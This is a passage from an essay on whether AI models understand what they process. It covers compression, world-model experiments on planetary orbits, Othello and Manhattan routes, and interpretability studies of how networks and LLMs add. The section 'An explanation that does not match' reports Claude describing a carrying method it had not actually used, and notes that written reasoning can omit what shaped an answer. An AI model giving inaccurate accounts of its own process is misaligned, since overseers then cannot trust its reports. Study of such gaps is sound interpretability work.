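Hinton argues that compression could make machines better than people at finding analogies, a skill people value. An ideal code uses as many bits for a word as its surprisal, so a model that predicts a text better can also store it in less space. Hinton says that a network saves space in its weights by learning structure that different subjects share. He asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that the scales of energy and time are very different, but that a hotter heap generates heat faster, just as more neutrons produce more neutrons faster. He believes that a network encodes the common pattern, in this case a chain reaction, once and reuses it, and that it must have found hundreds of analogies that no person has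 seen.

Networks differ greatly in how much they have to compress their training text. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than half the size of its training text, so it had room to memorize a lot. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion weights, or 16 gigabytes, for roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text, so it has to leave out nearly everything it can't reconstruct from a more general pattern.

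The compost heap is weak evidence for the final step. Hinton already knew the answer when he asked the question, so GPT-4 did not find an analogy that people had missed, and it may have read texts about runaway processes that mention both compost heaps and atom bombs. Psychologists who tested an early ChatGPT on new analogy problems they had written reported in The Psychologist that it scored from somewhat below to somewhat above the average college student. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reordered the alphabet in one type of problem in 2024, people did much better than the GPT models of the time, although the original testers replied that GPT-4 could solve such problems if it was allowed to run code to count letters. These studies test whether a model can complete an analogy someone else has set up. To test the claim about hundreds of undiscovered analogies, the model would have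 to propose analogies itself, and experts would have to judge whether they are new and useful.

### Doing more with less

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld gave compression a larger role in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). On his account, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. The definition doesn't mention experience or brains, so it could apply to a machine, and it allows for a machine to understand something better than a person does.

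Which side it favours depends on what counts as the representation. If the whole system counts, the LLM's representation is shorter, since Hinton gives it a trillion weights against the brain's hundred trillion connections, though it is doubtful that the two can be compared. If only what a physicist uses to think about gravity counts, the representation fits on one line, and nobody has shown that an LLM answers questions about gravity from anything as short. A defender of the machine can object that the line is useful only to someone who has spent years learning mathematics, and that this learning is also stored in the physicist's brain.

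In Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute contrasts the parsimony of science, which uses few laws to explain as much as possible, with the "megamony" of machine learning. He says LLMs are "super-functional" without being intelligent, just as a car moves faster than a person on an even surface but doesn't *run* faster. In a comment for the Santa Fe Institute, he compares LLMs to a big library and an abacus, tools that people should not confuse with understanding.

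The car comparison is a good warning about words, but a car is still useful to someone who needs to reach the next town. The library comparison fits a model's store of facts and little else, since a library doesn't answer a question that none of its books discusses. An abacus needs a person who understands the problem to move the beads, whereas an LLM can often work out which calculation a problem requires. Krakauer is right that owning a tool doesn't give anyone understanding, but that doesn't settle whether an LLM itself has any.

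Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use the comparison in an argument directed at Hinton by name. They distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is highly capable, but it can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. A mathematician may be poor at arithmetic and still explain more and more with a modest set of ideas. The inverse-square law, for example, describes gravity and, with small changes, electric forces and the fading of sound. For Krakauer and colleagues, intelligence means doing "more with less", and LLMs so far do more with more. They expect many of the models' capabilities to exceed human ones, as those of calculators long ago did in arithmetic.

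The models use more energy than a human brain. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 10.5 megawatt-hours over sixty years, so the training used about as much energy as 120 brains do in that time. But one trained model can serve millions of people.

Hinton and his critics disagree most sharply about how knowledge should spread. Hinton has argued that digital systems have an advantage because many copies of a network can each learn from different data and then pool the changes to their weights, while people can only pass on a few words at a time. Krakauer and colleagues regard teaching with so few words as an achievement. People can teach mathematics with a sketch and some symbols, but only because the learner understands them. Krakauer and colleagues cite research in which monkeys and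 humans learned by trial and error to group arbitrary symbols by context, and developed a similar pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Humans given verbal instructions could produce that pattern in minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this in an LLM. But LLMs do follow instructions for new tasks, and the instructions change the activity inside the network, though not its weights. Researchers could test whether a sentence of instruction produces the same internal pattern as long training.

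Doing more with less is a sensible goal for people, who have short lives and small memories. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge these limits when they call it the hallmark of intelligence "for our cognitively limited species". They also accept that some problems may have only brute-force solutions. A preference for short theories would be a handicap on such problems, which include much of language if Norvig is right about the big game and the quaking bowels. On other problems, Hinton's account also has networks doing more with less, because they store the idea of a chain reaction once and use it for both bombs and compost. He and his critics therefore disagree at least as much about what is inside the networks as about what intelligence is.

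## Networks that predict planetary orbits and Othello moves

A chatbot's answers can't establish what is inside the network, partly because nobody can write down everything that lies behind a text. Researchers know exactly what lies behind the data in a simulated solar system or a board game, so they can train a network only on positions or moves and then check whether it has learned the forces or the board. They say a network has a world model when something inside it preserves the structure of the world and the network uses it to produce its outputs.

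### What Newton's law adds to Kepler's ellipses

Ptolemy's method can reproduce almost any closed path if the astronomer adds enough circles, so it gives little reason to expect one orbit rather than another. Kepler's laws rule out far more. The third links a planet's year T to its average distance a from the Sun:

T² = a³

if T is in Earth years and a in multiples of the Earth's distance. Mars is 1.52 times as far away as the Earth, so its year must last about 1.9 Earth years.

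According to Newton, two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with the force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. In Newton's version of Kepler's third law, the mass M of the central body, in multiples of the Sun's mass, appears as well:

M × T² = a³.

Newton's version of Kepler's third law can be used to calculate Jupiter's mass from the orbit of a single moon. Io circles Jupiter at 0.00282 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, once every 0.00484 years. Dividing the cube of the distance by the square of the period gives about 0.00096, so Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Kepler could have predicted Io's position next week just as well, but no amount of observation would have let him calculate Jupiter's mass from his own law, because it doesn't include mass.

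### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would make the same step from predicting orbits to identifying the force behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and left out the planets' tiny pull on one another. The network was a transformer, the kind used in LLMs, with 109 million weights. It received only lists of positions and had to predict the next one.

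The network's predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had predicted that the planet would stay where it was. A hundred steps ahead, the error was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further (fine-tuning) on a new task, predicting forces. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points and had it predict the rest. Someone who knew Newton's law would need very few examples to recognize the numbers as forces, but the network's predictions were poor.

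In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the network had to predict only the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through formulas for one that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions obeyed. They did this for five different samples (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to"):

| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's predictions |
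|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, so doubling a planet's distance would not change the force on it, whereas under Newton's law the force would fall to a quarter. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicts the force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

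The search program returns a formula even when the network's predictions follow no simple rule, and the formula then largely describes the errors in those predictions. The table therefore does not show five theories of gravity. But the experiment does show that this network, after fine-tuning, predicted orbits much better than it predicted the force in Newton's law, which those orbits obey.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three LLMs, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text certainly included Newton's law. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, but wasn't told that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other positions were poor, though a student might also fail to recognize unlabelled numbers as gravitational forces. The test was small, with five solar systems, and the models date from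 2025.

### The inductive bias probe

The force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It examines how a model generalizes from a few examples to new cases, which reveals the model's assumptions about the world.

Let φ(x) be the state of the world that an input x leads to, such as the board after a list of moves. Vafa and colleagues make up many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state. Fine-tuning the network on one of these datasets, D, produces a predictor m_D. They then compare its answers for pairs of inputs x and x′, using two measures:

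- R-IB, the bias towards *respecting* state, is the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′).
- D-IB, the bias towards *distinguishing* states, is 1 minus the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

A lamp with one button is simple enough to work these out by hand. The lamp is off at first, and each press toggles it. The inputs are one, two, three and four presses. The lamp is on after one or three presses and off after two or four. A task assigns the answer 0 or 1 to "on" and 0 or 1 to "off", which makes four possible tasks. In each task, the learner sees the right answers for one press and for four presses.

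A learner that tracks the lamp will treat three presses like one and two like four. A learner that goes by input length will treat two presses like one and three like four, which also fits both examples in every task. A third learner ignores the input and always repeats the answer for one press.

| Learner | Answers for 1, 2, 3, 4 presses if on = 1, off = 0 | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the lamp | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
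| Goes by length | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ignores the input | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learner that goes by length gives one and three presses the same answer only in the two tasks where "on" and "off" share an answer. The same is true of two and four presses, so its R-IB is 0.5. Among pairs with different states, it always gives one and two presses the same answer, and likewise three and four. It gives one and four the same answer in half the tasks, and likewise two and three. The average agreement is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75, so D-IB is 0.25. Even the learner that tracks the lamp gets a D-IB of 0.5, because half the tasks give both states the same answer. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect. They need both measures because the learner that ignores its input has a perfect R-IB.

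Masses and positions vary continuously, so the version of the probe used for orbits measures how similar the network's answers are. The network often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with very similar states.

### Three missing assumptions

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues offered an explanation, arguing that the network had lacked three general assumptions about the world, none of them about gravity.

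One is that nearby places are alike. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words in a vocabulary. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Training only partly fixed this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the true coordinates from the network's representations of the bins, they got an R² of 0.86. A network that represents the planets' positions imprecisely can hardly learn how the force depends on distance. Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers solves this problem.

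However, when a network predicts positions as ordinary numbers, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and small errors grow until the planet falls into the Sun or flies off to infinity. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

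The network still did not settle on Newton's approach. It lacked the assumption that the immediate past is enough. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's present position and velocity determine its future, and over short intervals the last two positions supply both. If Δt is the time between observations,

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. Suppose the Sun is at (0, 0), its pull causes an acceleration of 1/r², and Δt is 0.2. A planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987), close to the true position of (0.9801, 0.1987).

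Liu and colleagues varied the network's context length, the number of past positions it could use. With a context of two, a simple readout of the network's internal numbers recovered the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, but the measurements of the ellipse at only about 0.9. With a context of 100, it recovered the ellipse at about 0.998 and the force at about 0.9. So the network with the short context had become Newtonian and the one with the long context Keplerian, with a gradual change at the lengths in between.

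The claim that pattern learners cannot find laws is therefore too strong. A standard transformer learned to compute the force of gravity after three changes that were general enough to suit most of classical mechanics. Earlier networks recovered the law of gravitation only with more specific help, such as having Newton's laws of motion built into their design.

But limiting the network to two positions is still a large hint, because it assumes that the past matters only through the present state, which is a good part of Newton's mechanics. The task was also easier than the original. There was only one planet and the Sun's mass never changed, so the network did not have to discover how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the network but did not repeat the fine-tuning test that Vafa and colleagues' network had failed.

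The Keplerian network also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Training rewards only prediction, so it did not push a network that could use its whole memory towards a Newtonian model. This is a problem for Sutskever's view that predicting well means understanding the reality that produced the data, since in this simple setting the better predictor represented the cause of the motion less accurately.

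### Physics that fine-tuning erased

The same month, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test was at fault. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it can destroy the knowledge a researcher is looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and fitted only a simple readout to predict the force from the network's internal numbers. On new solar systems, the readout was off by 24.5% on average, and its correlation with the true force was 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the error was 81.5% and the correlation 0.05.

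Internò and colleagues traced the damage to the layers that had encoded the planet's speed and distance. The stars in the fine-tuning data all had the same mass, while those in the original training data varied widely in mass. They think the network didn't keep what it had learned about motion in general because fitting such narrow data didn't require it.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Networks had failed to learn simulations of exploding stars, and an estimate of the gas's energy taken from an unchanged network was off by 140%. Fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, presumably by teaching the network what it was being tested on.

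These results show that fine-tuning is a poor guide to what a network knew beforehand. But an average error of 24.5% is far too large for a physical law, and the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contains the correct 1/r² plus an extra term. Vafa and colleagues can also reply that they were asking whether the network *uses* its knowledge on new problems. Knowledge of gravity is of little use if it disappears when the network is asked about forces.

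Failures can have other causes too. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), which examines networks trained to predict video, points out that a law can't determine how things move without a starting state. A video that looks physically wrong may therefore come from applying the right law to the wrong state.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and all the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change squares far from the new disc.

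For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "C4, E3". They gave it no rules and no indication that there was a board. The goal was to predict legal moves, not good ones. Othello has far too many possible games to memorize, but more than 99% of the network's predictions were legal.

The researchers used probes to test whether the Othello network kept track of the board. A probe is a small program that predicts what is on a given square from the numbers inside the network. The simplest kind, a linear probe, only multiplies those numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. Linear probes correctly classified squares as black, white or empty only about 75% of the time, compared with about 62% for always guessing the most likely answer. Probes that were small networks themselves reached over 98%, but a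 probe that powerful might be computing part of the answer itself.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player who moves next. The earlier linear probes had tested for black and white instead. Using "mine" and "yours" suits the model's task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were correct up to 99.6% of the time.

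A probe shows only that the information is there. To find out whether Othello-GPT uses it, Nanda and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers in the middle of a game so that one disc appeared to have the other colour. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors without the change and 0.1 with it. The original researchers had already shown that such edits work even for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network could not have been recalling a similar game.

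Like Bender and Koller's octopus, Othello-GPT had access only to a stream of symbols. It still reconstructed the board that gave the symbols their order, and used it to predict moves. This refutes the idea that a network trained on sequences can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller on meaning, since nothing connects the network's squares with a real board.

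### One board or many rules of thumb

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the network first updates its internal board and then computes the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board. Most squares are full by then, and the empty ones are increasingly likely to be legal, so it may be using a quicker method. Altering the internal board late in the game still changed the network's moves, so it seems to use more than one method at once.

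Researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 came to doubt the first step as well. They found that the network seems to build its board from many rules that each cover a small area. Under one such rule, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The network also needs separate rules for other parts of the board, whereas a person learns one rule about trapped discs and applies it everywhere.

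A person follows a game of Othello by updating the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it has to combine clues about the whole game in a few steps.

Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe to a similar Othello network. Its top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB 0.62. An identical network never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the network more inclined to base its answers on the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues suspected that it was grouping boards by their legal moves. Two boards can differ by several discs and still allow the same moves, in which case the differences don't matter for predicting moves, and the network did give more similar answers for such pairs.

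Other results in the same paper are more favourable. When Vafa and colleagues trained the network to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network without Othello training. It had evidently learned a good deal about the discs from predicting moves. The inductive bias scores came from small datasets limited to the first ten moves, so they may understate how much it had learned.

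### An impossible map of Manhattan

Keyon Vafa had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study, which he describes in Harvard University's article. He and his colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan and asked it for new routes. Its directions were accurate 99% of the time. But the map that the researchers drew from its routes contained invented roads, jumps across Central Park and diagonal streets through the grid.

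Vafa says that the network had one map of Manhattan when it turned right and a completely different one when it turned left. This mattered little on familiar kinds of routes, but the network's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours.

The impossible map shows that the network's local knowledge did not fit together. Many people likewise know several routes through their own city but couldn't draw one map on which all the routes fit. Something inside the network may still have resembled Manhattan, because directions that are right 99% of the time must reflect the streets somehow.

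### What having a world model requires

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to turn the phrase into something that experiments can check. They look for a simple function, such as a linear probe, that turns the numbers inside a network into the state of the world. They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The model must be *learned*. An equally simple function should not be able to read the same state from the input.
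- It must be *emergent*, meaning that the task doesn't simply ask for it. If a network has to report the board, it is no surprise to find a board inside.
- It must be *causal*, so that changing it changes the output in the way the model predicts.

The criteria don't include accuracy, so a table of move sequences that predicted every board in tic-tac-toe would not count as a model of the game. Othello-GPT meets the criteria, at least approximately, because it received only moves, had to produce only moves, and changed its predictions when Nanda and colleagues changed its internal representation of the board. The evidence for the Newtonian orbit network is weaker because Liu and colleagues could read the force inside the network but didn't alter that force to see whether the predicted orbit changed.

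Vafa and colleagues set a higher standard, since they expect a world model to guide how a network handles *new* tasks. The two standards resemble the model-based and ability-based accounts of understanding. Othello-GPT has a model of the board by the first standard, but the evidence is mixed by the second, much as it would be for the student whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it.

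Li and colleagues also allow for *local* world models, which work only for some kinds of input, and suspect that these are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. They add that a network may combine a world model with rules of thumb. If so, there will often be no yes-or-no answer to whether it has a world model.

### Is a patchwork worse than a law?

A set of local rules can be at least as accurate as a general law. The orbit network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that computed forces, even though the data came from Newton's equations. In Othello, the exact rules do slightly better, since a short program that applies them never suggests an illegal move. But we have those rules only because people invented the game. A subject as irregular as language may have no short law that could outperform local rules.

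Newton's law clearly transfers to new problems better than a patchwork of rules does. The law applies to Io, to a comet and to a stone dropped on the Moon, while the orbit network did badly when it had to predict forces instead of positions. A patchwork can still be useful for new tasks that resemble the old one, as counting Othello discs resembles predicting moves.

The law is also shorter to state and easier to learn. The rules of Othello fit in a paragraph, while Othello-GPT has 25 million weights. However, applying a law can take a lot of computation. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, but there is no general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract one another, so astronomers have to calculate them step by step. Othello-GPT gets from a long list of moves to an answer in eight layers.

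Whether a fitted pattern or the law of gravity is better therefore depends on how much the next problem differs from the last one. A network that fits ellipses may be enough to predict where Mars will be next month, but landing a spacecraft there requires the law, because a spacecraft leaves its ellipse when it fires its engine.

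## How neural networks add numbers

Addition is a good task for comparing a network's method with a human one because almost everyone has learned to add on paper, column by column. It is also one of the few tasks for which researchers have worked out what most of a network's components do.

### From memorizing to calculating

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Counting past 112 starts again from 0, so 55 + 71 equals 13 instead of 126. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 56 comes after 55.

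The network soon got all its training sums right, but its accuracy on sums it hadn't trained on stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein. One of them had discovered it by accident after leaving a training run going while on holiday.

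The network had more than 200,000 weights, more than enough to memorize about 3,800 sums. It went beyond memorizing because of weight decay, a training rule that keeps pulling every weight towards zero, so that only weights that help reduce the error stay large. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on this task only memorized the sums.

The network only memorized answers during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it built a general method alongside the memorized answers, but its test results hardly changed. Accuracy on new sums jumped only when weight decay then removed the memorized answers, which needed larger weights than the general method. Anyone judging the network by its test score after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had learned nothing general, although the method was largely in place.

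### Turning numbers into angles

The method treats numbers as rotations. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a rotation of 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Adding them gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so 9 + 5 gives 2 on the clock.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

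sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

The cosine and sine of 270 degrees are 0 and −1, and those of 150 degrees are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which are the values for 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

To turn this position back into a number, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c

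The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. But 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock also score 0.87, and on a clock with 113 hours the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998. The slightest inaccuracy could then tip the result. The network avoids this by doing the same sum on several circles that turn at different speeds and adding up the scores. Two circles are enough to show the effect on the 12-hour clock:

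| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score on the ordinary circle | Score on a circle five times as fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

On each circle alone, the runner-up scores only 0.13 less than the right answer. But the circles have different runners-up, so when the scores from all the circles are added, the right answer leads by 1.

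Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five circles, which turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as the basic one. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2. Removing any one of the five from the network's output raised its error sharply. Removing everything except the five cut the error by 70%, so the rest had only been adding error.

A person would work out that 55 + 71 is 126 and then subtract 113. The network never computes 126, because going once around the circle has the same effect as subtracting 113. The network's method works for every pair of numbers, but only on a clock with 113 hours. Someone who has grasped the idea can switch to a 24-hour clock at once, while the network would have to train again.

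Not all networks use this method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes an alternative, the "pizza", which uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle, and notes that one network can run several methods in parallel. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could change what a network learned.

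Multiplication had looked much messier than addition, because networks seemed to use every possible speed of circle. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to how researchers analysed the network, and finds that the network turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore amounts to adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵. This equals 5 modulo 7, the same as 12. The network adds such exponents on circles. If researchers fail to find a simple method inside a network, that is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

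### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial LLM, adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately. An LLM is much harder to analyze than a network that only adds. It represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to many unrelated things.

The researchers got around this by training a second network to reproduce the first one's computations using different units. Only a few of these units, called features, are active at a time, and each tends to respond to one recognizable thing. The researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and kept the strongest links. To find out what a feature did in addition, they charted when it was active across all sums of two numbers below 100. A feature for sums of roughly a certain size appears as a diagonal band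 on the chart, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of dots.

One path through Claude estimated that the sum was about 92. Another looked only at the last digits, 6 and 9, and determined that the answer ended in 5. Neither path could have answered alone, but together they pointed to 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate only had to be within 4 of the correct sum. An estimate of 89 would have pointed to 85 instead.

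People sometimes check a bill in a similar way, by asking whether the total looks about right and ends in the right digit, but they rarely calculate the total that way. The schoolbook method is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This takes longer, but it works for numbers of any length, whereas the study of 36 and 59 gives no reason to expect that Claude's paths would handle twenty-digit numbers.

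### An explanation that does not match

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method works, but Claude had not used it. Claude had to find its own way to add, and it probably described carrying because its training text contained many human explanations of that method and nothing about Claude's own internal computations.

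In its announcement, Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work either. Psychologists have found that people give false explanations too. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position.

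So an explanation from a person or a machine is poor evidence of how they arrived at an answer, but better evidence that they know a method. A teacher who hears a pupil explain carrying can expect the pupil to carry correctly in the next sum, because children learn to explain the method by using it. Claude's explanation is a weaker guide to how it will do on sums it answers without writing out the steps. When a model does write out each step before answering, its explanation is more closely linked to how it gets the answer, because the written steps become input for the later ones. However, researchers have found that written reasoning can also leave out what influenced an answer.

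### One calculator for months, days and hours

In a 2026 study, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found a more general method in a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024. The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe the study in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. Like other LLMs, the model represents the months on a circle with 12 positions and the days of the week on a circle with 7. The obvious way to find the month eight months after June would be to turn the 12-month circle.

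The model instead converts June to 6, then adds 6 and 8 using a group of just 28 neurons in one layer. The same neurons also handle ordinary sums, weekdays and hours. They use circles with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions, which suit decimal numbers. On the circle with 5 positions, 14 falls in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but on the circle with 20, each has its own position. Later layers subtract 12 from 14 and convert the result to February.

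This resembles how a person counts months as numbers, and it is better evidence of a general grasp of addition than a thousand correct sums would be. If the same 28 neurons handle plain numbers, dates and times, success on one kind of question is a reason to expect success on the others. This finding does not settle how Llama models add in general, because Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3 relied on rules of thumb, each active only for a limited range of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B is also far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

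### Concepts, facts and principles

In an earlier paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz used such findings to divide understanding in LLMs into three tiers. They started from a widespread view in philosophy that understanding something means grasping connections, and the tiers differ in what a model connects.

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in descriptions that did not name it, and in photographs. When researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said that it was the bridge. The feature therefore influenced what Claude said as well as responding to what it read.
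- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path that starts from "plays" and "sport" favours sports in general, and another that starts from the name favours basketball. Facts can also change, and Beckmann and Queloz's example of a network that keeps up with changes is Othello-GPT.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that generates them. The main example is the network that stopped memorizing sums modulo 113 and began to calculate them.

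There is less evidence that large models learn principles than that they learn features. Researchers have found millions of features in large models, but the best example of a principle comes from a tiny network trained on a single task. The 28 neurons identified in Llama provide some of the missing evidence for large models.

It is also unclear what the third tier requires. A pocket calculator carries out a general rule for addition, yet few people would say that it understands the principle. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that an engineer put the rule into the calculator, whereas the network learned its rule by compressing many examples. That answer makes understanding depend partly on how a system got its rule. Someone who considers only what a system contains or can do would have to credit the calculator with understanding too, or require more than a working rule, such as the ability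 to apply it to a clock with a different number of hours.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a limit of this kind. They call the network's grasp "crystallized", because it is fixed once training ends, and contrast it with the "fluid" ability to work out a new principle on the spot. As evidence that LLMs are weak at this, they cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. That evidence quickly became outdated. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model scored 97.5% on the original version of the test.

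### Many mechanisms for one answer

If a person can explain how to do something, people usually assume that they can also do it, predict what will happen if conditions change, and spot someone else's mistakes. This relies on the assumption that all these abilities come from a single understanding in a single place, which Queloz and Beckmann call monophonic. They argue that LLMs are polyphonic, meaning that many mechanisms of uneven reliability work in parallel and the output depends on how their contributions combine.

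They compare an LLM to a jury whose members are replaced every morning. Each new panel reads the notes that earlier panels left and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, and others rely on how often a name comes up. Nobody presides, but the jury has to give one verdict on the last day.

Having many mechanisms can make a system more robust. When GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", certain components copy "Mary" into the answer. If researchers switch one of them off, others in later layers take over. In 2026, Chen and colleagues (not the group that compared definitions of understanding) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, each time penalizing the connections found in earlier searches. They found several sets with little overlap. When Claude added numbers, two mechanisms that would each have failed alone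 produced the right answer together, so finding a crude rule of thumb inside a model does not show that its answers are unreliable.

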